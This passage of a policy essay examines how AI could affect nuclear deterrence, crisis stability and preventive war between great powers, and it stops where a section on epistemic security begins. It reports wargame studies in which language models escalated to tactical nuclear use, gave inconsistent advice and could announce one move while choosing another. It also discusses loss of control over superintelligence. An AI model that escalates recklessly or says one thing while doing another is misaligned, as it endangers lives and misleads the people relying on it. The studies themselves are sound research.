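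Cybersecurity has the same delay, though it is shorter. An attacker and a defender might both use AI to find a flaw on the same day, but the attacker can exploit it at once, while a hospital may take months to install the fix. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens warns against slowing defensive work while adversaries speed up their attacks. That is a good reason to exempt defensive tools from a general slowdown, but not to speed up everything. Developers could give a flaw-finding tool to the people who maintain important software first, and release it to everyone else only after those maintainers had fixed the flaws.

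## Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A state is unlikely to launch a nuclear attack if it expects to lose its own cities in return. The threat works only if the attacked state has a second-strike capability, meaning it can still retaliate after the attack. Strategic stability, in which no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first even in a crisis, is hard to maintain unless rivals trust their own ability to retaliate.

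Missile silos and airfields don't move, so an attacker knows where to aim. Several states therefore keep some missiles on submarines or trucks. These would survive an attack mainly because the attacker wouldn't know where they were.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could undermine this arrangement in at least three ways, apart from the risk that states start a preventive war over AI itself. It could help a state locate its rival's nuclear weapons, and it could speed up or distort military decisions. It could also make autonomous weapons so cheap and numerous that states, or even private groups, could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. The victim might eventually threaten nuclear retaliation to stop the attacks. Swarms of these weapons might also destroy missiles or command posts before anyone could respond.

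Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 partly tests the idea about cheap weapons. Drones launched from trucks damaged long-range bombers, including some of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. A similar attack on a state with only a few launchers could be much more dangerous.

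### How better detection weakens deterrence

A navy looking for a submarine has to pick a faint signal out of a mass of data. Microphones on the seabed record ships, storms and whales as well as submarines. AI can search these recordings much faster than human analysts. It can also search pictures of roads and forests for missile trucks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that state B has five submarines at sea with 40 warheads each, or 200 in all. State A is considering a surprise attack. The number of warheads B would have left depends on A's chance of finding and destroying each submarine.

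| A's chance against each submarine | Average number of B's warheads that survive | Chance that B loses all five submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 100 | 3% |
| 80% | 40 | 33% |
| 95% | 10 | 77% |

B's deterrent remains strong at first. Even when A has an 80% chance of destroying each submarine, there is a two in three chance that at least one survives, and that submarine's 40 warheads could destroy dozens of cities. A smaller force is far more vulnerable. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 50% chance of finding it has a 50% chance of destroying the whole force at sea.

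The last column assumes that A's chances against the five submarines are independent, which may be wrong for AI. A new way of recognising submarines might work against all of B's fleet or none of it. If B's leaders think there is an 80% chance that A has a method that works, the average number of surviving warheads is still 40, but the chance of losing everything rises from 33% to 80%.

Missile defences give B, already worried about detection, a second reason to doubt that its retaliation would get through. A defence that 200 warheads would overwhelm might stop most of a salvo of 40. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences, the "Golden Dome". *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, lists the Golden Dome among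 several signs that nuclear states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

### Fear of a breakthrough that has not happened

B's leaders might react long before A can find their submarines. A new class of submarine takes many years to design and build and then serves for decades, so planners have to guess what a rival's sensors will be able to do far in the future.

Suppose A has a 10% chance of destroying each of B's five submarines in a surprise attack today, and B's planners think there is a 20% chance that AI will raise that figure to 95% within ten years. On that estimate, a surprise attack in ten years would have about a 15% chance of destroying all five, compared with 0.001% now, and the planners would be negligent to ignore that risk.

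Some of B's options are fairly safe, such as building quieter submarines or more of them. Others are dangerous. B could prepare to launch its missiles as soon as its radars indicate an attack, before any warheads land. It could also let submarine captains fire without orders if they lose contact with the capital. Both policies protect B against a disarming strike but make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake. They could also stay in place for years even if the breakthrough never came.

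This is why RAND's 2018 paper, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, strongly emphasizes what adversaries believe AI can do. Such beliefs are hard to correct. A's navy can't prove it lacks a secret tracking system, and may not want to, because B's fear gives A some leverage.

Arms control used to limit some of these reactions. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Either country can now respond to a feared breakthrough by deploying more warheads, which might frighten the other.

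### What still hides submarines and missile trucks

Physics is the main reason to doubt that AI will soon make submarines easy to find. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so a satellite can't photograph a submarine far below the surface. Sound travels much further, but it bends as temperature and saltiness change, and the sea is noisy. AI can help detect weak signals, but only if they reach a sensor.

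False contacts are another obstacle. Suppose a navy divides a patrol area into 10,000 patches, one of which contains a submarine. Its AI recognises a submarine 95% of the time and wrongly reports one in 1% of empty patches. A single search would produce about 100 false contacts along with the real one. A second search would leave about one false contact if the errors were independent. But a wreck or a noisy current that caused a false contact in the first search would probably cause one again.

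The attacker also has to know where every target is at the same time, and targets move. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. In that time, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 25 kilometres if the terrain allowed it, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, the attacker would need about 70 warheads to cover the area. Roads and terrain limit where a truck can go, which helps the attacker, but continuous satellite coverage would help much more.

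Defenders can respond by building dummy launchers, towing devices that imitate a submarine's sound, jamming satellites or keeping trucks in tunnels until a crisis. AI could help them too. A navy can run its detection software on recordings of its own submarines and fix whatever gives them away. Image-recognition systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and a defender who learned what they were could design camouflage to cause them.

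These obstacles make it unlikely that AI will soon let anyone disarm the United States or Russia in a single strike. They offer less protection to states with few submarines or few places to hide their trucks. They also apply mainly to existing kinds of sensors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that general AI systems could contribute to military technology by speeding up science as a whole, and a new kind of sensor might get around some of these obstacles.

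Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, as Perry World House points out. A navy with an excellent detection model would still need enough ships and aircraft to follow up on what the model detects. The delay gives a rival time to adapt, but it does less to calm the rival's fears, because an outsider can't easily see how far adoption has progressed.

### False alarms and forged evidence

States that fear a disarming strike depend more on early warning, the satellites and radars that detect incoming missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

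AI might have prevented that alarm by comparing the satellite's report with other data and recognising the reflection. But Petrov also had doubts about the system, which was new. An officer who had watched an AI system perform perfectly for ten years would find it harder to dismiss the same warning. Both effects matter:

Yearly risk of a mistaken launch = false alarms per year × chance that leaders launch in response to one

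Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, and leaders would act on one in a thousand. The yearly risk of nuclear war from a false alarm is then one in 10,000. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but leaders come to trust the system so much that they would act on one in 50, the risk doubles to two in 10,000 despite the system's greater accuracy.

Nobody knows whether trust would grow that much. Leaders have strong reasons to hesitate before a nuclear launch, however good their equipment is. A state can also keep the benefit of fewer alarms by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone treats a warning as real. The danger is greatest when one AI system combines all the data and gives leaders a single answer, because they can't see when the radar and satellite data conflict.

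Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than ordinary error. Geist and Lohn worried that an adversary could subvert military decisions by manipulating the AI systems involved in them. A terrorist group or third country that wanted two nuclear powers to fight could try to feed false data to one of them. Even a failed attempt could be dangerous if the victim blamed the wrong state.

An AI system could also interfere with nuclear forces without anyone ordering an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks. If an AI system disrupted a nuclear command network, they said, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. They urged both governments to prepare for such a case.

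### Less time to decide, and more reliance on machines

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in much less than half an hour, and leaders lose part of that time while their staff check the warning. AI could save some of that time by analysing the data in seconds, but it could also leave leaders less time if a rival uses it to plan and attack faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that shorter decision times would cause errors and leave no time for a hotline call. They also accept that AI could lower the risk if it gave more reliable or more rational advice than people do.

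Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet that their system had mistaken for a missile, killing both men aboard. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time, and most of what they knew about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

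A launch decision would involve more people and far higher stakes, but a president who receives a three-page summary that AI helped write is in a similar position to the Patriot crew. If the software has left out a reason for doubt, the president may never learn of it. Perry World House makes the related point that AI's military effects "run through organizations" and do not depend only on what a particular model can do.

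States also have an incentive to reduce human control over nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. It is easier to challenge a leader who might back down than a machine that is certain to fire. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might therefore want an automatic response, even though a false alarm could then start a war.

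### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when they play national leaders or advise them. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much longer game for three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear superpowers in a dispute over alliances, resources, territory or the survival of a regime.

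Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model knew the move was unintended. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

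In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
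| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated moves that were already extreme. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the difference.

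A larger study found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend what to do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

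Claude never recommended nuclear use in its answers about escalation, and each of the other models did so in fewer than 2% of theirs. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% exists because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models could win, and they faced an opponent who could hit back and take territory. The models in the other study answered one question and never saw the consequences.

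The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants AI advice. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An adviser who switches between the two when asked the same question again is not much use in a crisis, although consistency alone wouldn't make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and also recommended nuclear use most often.

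The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference may partly reflect real differences in policy, since some states openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

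These figures don't estimate how often a state would use nuclear weapons. Nobody dies in a game, and a model that loses one doesn't face voters, generals or a ruined country. Payne's instructions made some simulated leaders risk-seeking or told them that an opportunity might never return, which encourages bold play. Real leaders can consult allies, ask for more information or negotiate in private, but the benchmark's fixed answers didn't include these options. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

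Payne suggests two reasons why the models used nuclear weapons so readily when no state has done so since 1945. Models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. Or people may be less restrained than they seem, because history contains few severe nuclear crises and a worse one might have ended differently. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same game with human players. In an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

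The most useful experiment would test people and AI together. Researchers could put experienced officers in the same simulated crisis, give AI advice to half of them, and sometimes make the advice wrong. Comparing the two groups would show how much the advice changes decisions, and the deliberate errors would show how often officers catch bad advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on this kind of interaction. Until researchers run such an experiment with officers and nuclear scenarios, the simulations are good evidence that models can give dangerous and unstable advice, but only weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

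### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Perry World House cautions that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch missiles by themselves, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

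The United States and China made their best-known statement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares it with what the two governments said after Xi met President Trump at the White House in September 2026. In their accounts of the meeting, China said that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

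Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the 2024 statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

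These promises are useful because a government that has publicly ruled out automatic launch would face some political backlash for building a system capable of it, and officers who oppose such a system can point to the promise. But both countries could keep their word and still increase the danger in most of the ways described above. For example, a navy could use AI to track its rival's submarines even if the president makes every launch decision, and an early-warning system could give the president a false report. The word "involved" also sets a low standard, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after 30 seconds would meet it.

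Using AI in conventional war could also raise the risk of nuclear war. In May 2025 a conflict between India and Pakistan led within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. If an air force in a war like that used AI to choose targets, the software might select a missile truck without detecting that it carried a nuclear weapon. A person could approve the strike, and the other side might take it as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

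It is also hard to check whether a state is keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see how much a general relies on software, and no government will open its nuclear command system to a rival. Lonergan points out that the arrangements made in September have no means of verification or enforcement. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the chance of accidental escalation by making rivals less secretive and helping them communicate.

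Perry World House is fairly hopeful about cooperation of this kind. It argues that concern about AI has already helped governments make modest progress on nuclear risk while traditional arms control has stalled. It also doubts that AI is changing too fast for agreements to keep up, because armed forces adopt AI slowly. Since private companies develop much of the technology, some standards for testing it are already public, and states could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programmes.

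The incident channel could help in the case the American and Chinese experts described, where an AI system disrupts a command network and nobody knows who is responsible. A government could call immediately to say that it had not ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered one would say the same thing. In Payne's games, where 86% of matches included an accident, opponents could not tell unintended escalation from deliberate escalation. A message would be more convincing if the two governments had agreed in advance what evidence to send with it, such as records of what the system did and proof that it had been shut down.

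## Does competition over AI make war between great powers more likely?

Two great powers that trust their nuclear forces and talk often could still go to war if one expected AI to put the other far ahead. How dangerous that expectation is depends on why states go to war.

### Why rivals fight instead of making a deal

War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B both want territory worth 100 units. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 units. On average, A would gain 50 units from a war and B would gain 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war.

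James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree. They may hide how strong or determined they are, and they may be unable to trust a rival to keep a deal after power has shifted.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is an example of hidden strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more than Russia about both armies, but it couldn't use this knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians would have dismissed claims of strength as boasting, and revealing the war plan would have helped them counter it. They made no real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack.

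Talking doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In Fearon's model, a state that loses nothing by lying will say whatever makes its rival demand least, so the rival learns nothing from what it says. In July 1914, Russian warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can be more convincing if it does something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that can itself cause the war.

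### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way.

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows the reasoning. Suppose A and B both want something that yields 100 units a year for ten years. The winner of a war gets the full yield from then on, and each side loses 100 units by fighting. B has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 400 units to B (half of 1,000, minus 100).

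Next year, a new technology will cut B's chance of winning to 20%. With nine years left, fighting will then be worth only 80 units to B (a fifth of 900, minus 100). From that point, A can keep B from fighting by offering it 80 units in total. Even if A lets B have all 100 units in the first year, B ends up with 180.

| B's situation | B's total over ten years |
|---|---|
| B fights now | 400 on average |
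| B waits, and its chance of winning drops to 20% next year | 180 at most |
| B waits, and its chance of winning falls by 3 points a year | 423 at most |
| A keeps a promise to give B 45 units every year | 450 |

B therefore attacks, although both states would do better if A kept the promise. B would then get 450 units and A 550, while each expects only 400 from a war. But nothing would stop A from breaking the promise a year later. As Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so B has a reason to attack even if it does not expect A to attack.

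Whether B's decline causes a war depends heavily on its speed. If B's chance of winning falls by only three points a year, fighting in the second year is still worth 323 units, so A can keep the peace by letting B have at least 77 of the first year's 100 units. A decline of roughly the same size need not cause a war if it is spread over a decade.

Fearon's own version has no final year. B attacks if:

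δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning now and p₂ is its chance from next year on. B's loss from war is c, measured in years' worth of the prize, and δ is the weight B gives to next year compared with this one. With δ at 0.9 and the sudden drop in the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. The formula applies only if c is small enough that B would still get something from a later deal, which excludes most nuclear wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces preventive wars and surprise attacks to the same mechanism.

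### How AI could shift power

AI could cause a sudden shift in power if it sped up the research that makes economies grow and weapons improve. If two economies started out equal, and AI raised growth in one to 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the faster one would be about three times as large as the other after five years and ten times as large after ten. A lead of a few months in software could turn into superiority lasting decades.

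Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously, though they note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. They argue that an American race to superintelligence has three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might provoke a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether.

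An AI race could lead to war partly because it makes the balance of power harder to judge. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. One side might also have broken into the other's networks without being noticed. Both could then enter a war expecting to win, much as Russia and Japan disagreed about their chances in 1904. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly points out that satellites can show how big data centres are, but not which algorithms they run.

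A capability can also appear suddenly and in private. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. A foreign analyst, even one who knew the size of every American data centre, could not have worked this out. Disclosure helps, but outsiders still can't tell what else an unreleased model can do.

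Superintelligence would also make promises much less reliable. The forum essay gives a better than 50% chance that a country that developed it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer punish that country for breaking a treaty, so they would have little reason to trust a promise it made beforehand. The essay suggests two possible remedies: better lie detection, so that leaders could prove they meant to keep their word, and AI systems that would refuse to help their own country dominate others.

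Rivals may have little time to work out such arrangements. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that the Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and military dialogue. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A state that saw its rival approaching a point of no return might feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

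Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over the island would end in war. If the United States and China both thought the chips would decide which of them led the world, each would find it harder to back down.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

One proposal, called mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is to prevent anyone from gaining such a lead. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the Cold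 War threat of nuclear retaliation. In the ten-year example, B could wait safely if it knew it could prevent the jump in A's chance of winning.

But the threat of sabotage could itself start a war. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a data centre. The state fires missiles at the building, and the conflict escalates, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons.

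Such mistakes could be common even with good spies. Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence in one year out of 20, and that spies detect this 90% of the time but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two in three alarms would then be false.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose limiting the danger with a range of responses, in which states would rely on covert sabotage and open cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. They argue that such measures, or the threat of them, would be cheaper and less likely to fail than the alternatives, including a massive investment in racing.

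This is a reasonable answer as long as the milder measures work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that they might not, because an AI project with strong security could use its own systems to find and fix weaknesses. Its rivals would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. MAIM also works only if every government expects the others to act on it. A government that saw its project as ordinary research might not realise that it was risking an attack.

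*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, questions whether the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It is also unclear what level of AI progress should trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, since a government would have little doubt that a warhead had exploded in one of its cities.

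Even if MAIM worked, it would probably only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build it without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the idea deserves study, because an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell whether MAIM or the race would raise it more. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make the United States more resilient, so that it could avoid disaster whichever course AI took. Resilience is a safer way than sabotage to reduce the motive for preventive war, because a state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack.

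### Why AI might not lead to war

Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive than the ten-year example suggests. If a war would do 1,000 units of damage to B, fighting now is worth −500 to B, so B does better to wait even if it gets nothing by waiting. Fearon, whose model explains why declining states attack, argues in the Perry World House volume that AI is unlikely to change this.

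His best example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Today its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to force it to give them up despite having more warheads and wealth. A country that fell behind in AI could similarly deter an attacker by threatening its cities. If AI produced a perfect missile defence, the weaker country might smuggle small nuclear devices across the border instead.

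This is a strong argument against assuming that an AI lead would bring world domination. If it is right, states also have less motive for preventive war, since a state that can still resist demands on its vital interests has less to fear from staying at peace. Fearon's argument depends on the weaker state keeping its second-strike capability, as most nuclear powers probably will for now. He complains that people who assume superintelligence would have unlimited powers leave nothing useful to discuss. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

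The fear of domination could also cause a war by mistake. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles off the island. A government might accept a similar risk if it believed a rival was months away from unlimited power, even if Fearon was right and that belief was false.

A lead in AI might also be too short to matter. *Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Catching up is often easier than pushing ahead, because a rival can copy published methods, train its own model on a leading model's answers, or steal the model itself. The cryptographic discoveries are consistent with short leads, since two companies made them separately. However, both companies are American, so this is weak evidence about the gap between countries.

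The tighter security that Christiano wants would make it harder for a country that has fallen behind to catch up, which would give it more reason to fear the future. Governments could reduce that fear somewhat by sharing evidence of what their systems can do while keeping the models secure.

Leaders may also not believe that AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less careful about losing control of AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

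Such doubts could disappear quickly after a dramatic demonstration. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a new, very general AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the system gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual processes. The exercises are only weak evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis, but they suggest that beliefs about AI's power affect how much risk people will accept.

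The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this framework to three scenarios and concludes that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. An attack seems more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than when it is trying to prevent one. This fits Fearon's account, because a country with a monopoly has the most power to lose when others catch up.

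### From regional wars to great-power war

Great powers can also be drawn into a war that starts between smaller states. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe three ways this could happen and ask how AI would affect each.

The most direct way for great powers to end up at war is to support opposite sides of a conflict. In the South China Sea, for example, a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines. AI could make such a crisis harder to control. An autonomous weapon might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and automated systems on both sides might respond before anyone understood what had happened. Brundage calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

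Kempkey and colleagues break down the risk into a chain:

Yearly risk = regional wars × chance that rival great powers join opposite sides × chance that this creates serious pressure to escalate × chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail

Suppose there are 60 regional wars in a year, and the three chances are 10%, 5% and 1%. The yearly risk of a great-power war is then 0.3%. If AI raises the chance that leaders fail to calm a crisis from 1% to 3%, the risk triples to 0.9%. Tripling the number of regional wars would have the same effect, so a small loss of control over crises can matter as much as a large increase in the number of wars.

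The main evidence against this route is that none of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues think this was due to successful crisis management, which depended on reliable communication and having hours to decide. The absence of a superpower war is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 50 proxy wars had each carried a 1% risk of escalation, there would still have been a 60% chance of no superpower war. But the Cold War does make a very high risk per conflict unlikely.

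Regional wars could also damage relations between great powers without drawing them in directly. Military governments in Africa's Sahel region expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Armenia moved closer to the West after Azerbaijan's 2023 offensive, which came while Russia was busy in Ukraine. A rival may be tempted to test a new protector's unproven promises. AI could help countries switch protectors faster, because cheap drones let a country support a partner with fewer soldiers. Fake videos could also make it harder to establish who started a fight.

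Regional wars can also speed up an arms race by showing which weapons work. In Ukraine, the Avengers software scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules that help them recognise targets. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share lessons and parts, and armed forces elsewhere have moved money into autonomous systems.

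This evidence clearly shows that the war in Ukraine has spread military AI, but not that it has made a great-power war more likely. Massed tank attacks there now suffer very heavy losses from cheap drones, and weapons that favour the defender should make a first strike less tempting. Kempkey and colleagues think regional wars raise the risk of a great-power war, but they say the effect could be small. They don't compare it with the risk of a great-power war that starts in some other way.

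### What the United States and China did in 2026

Whether the two countries are racing matters because each may respond to the other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the usual view of the payoffs, in which a country gets 3 units if neither side races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The two authors lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not lead to domination.

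With these numbers, a country gains nothing by racing alone, but it is still better off racing if its rival does. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. That claim is plausible if the rival is undecided, but much less plausible if it has already committed to racing.

In 2026, China did not seem to have committed itself to racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues found little in its public statements or behaviour to suggest that it had. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that almost all of the talk of China racing came from people connected with the United States. But a secret programme would leave few public signs, so this is better evidence about China's declared policy than about its intentions.

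President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration said it wanted global dominance in AI. But it also repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so winning was probably not its overriding priority.

Strict controls on chip exports help the United States keep its lead, but they may also convince China that it is about to fall permanently behind. In the ten-year example, B attacks for this reason. Looser controls make the shift in power smaller, but they also help China build military AI and could make the race closer. Controls would be less dangerous if China believed it could live safely with an American lead.

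Diplomacy improved in the autumn. The September summit produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel, and in November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

But the dialogue does little to stop either government from hiding its strength or breaking its promises. Neither has grounds to believe the other's account of its most advanced systems, for the same reason that Germany discounted Russia's warnings in 1914. Inspectors could change this if they were able to check what a data centre was doing without copying the models inside.

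The two countries could still cooperate on safety without trusting each other much. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since neither country would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence. Each could use these methods without trusting the other's stated intentions.

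## Does AI damage a society's ability to know what is true?

A government can handle a pandemic or a military crisis only if enough people agree on what is happening. Some researchers use the term epistemic security for the protection of collective epistemics, a society's ability to establish the truth and act on it. AI could damage that ability in three main ways:

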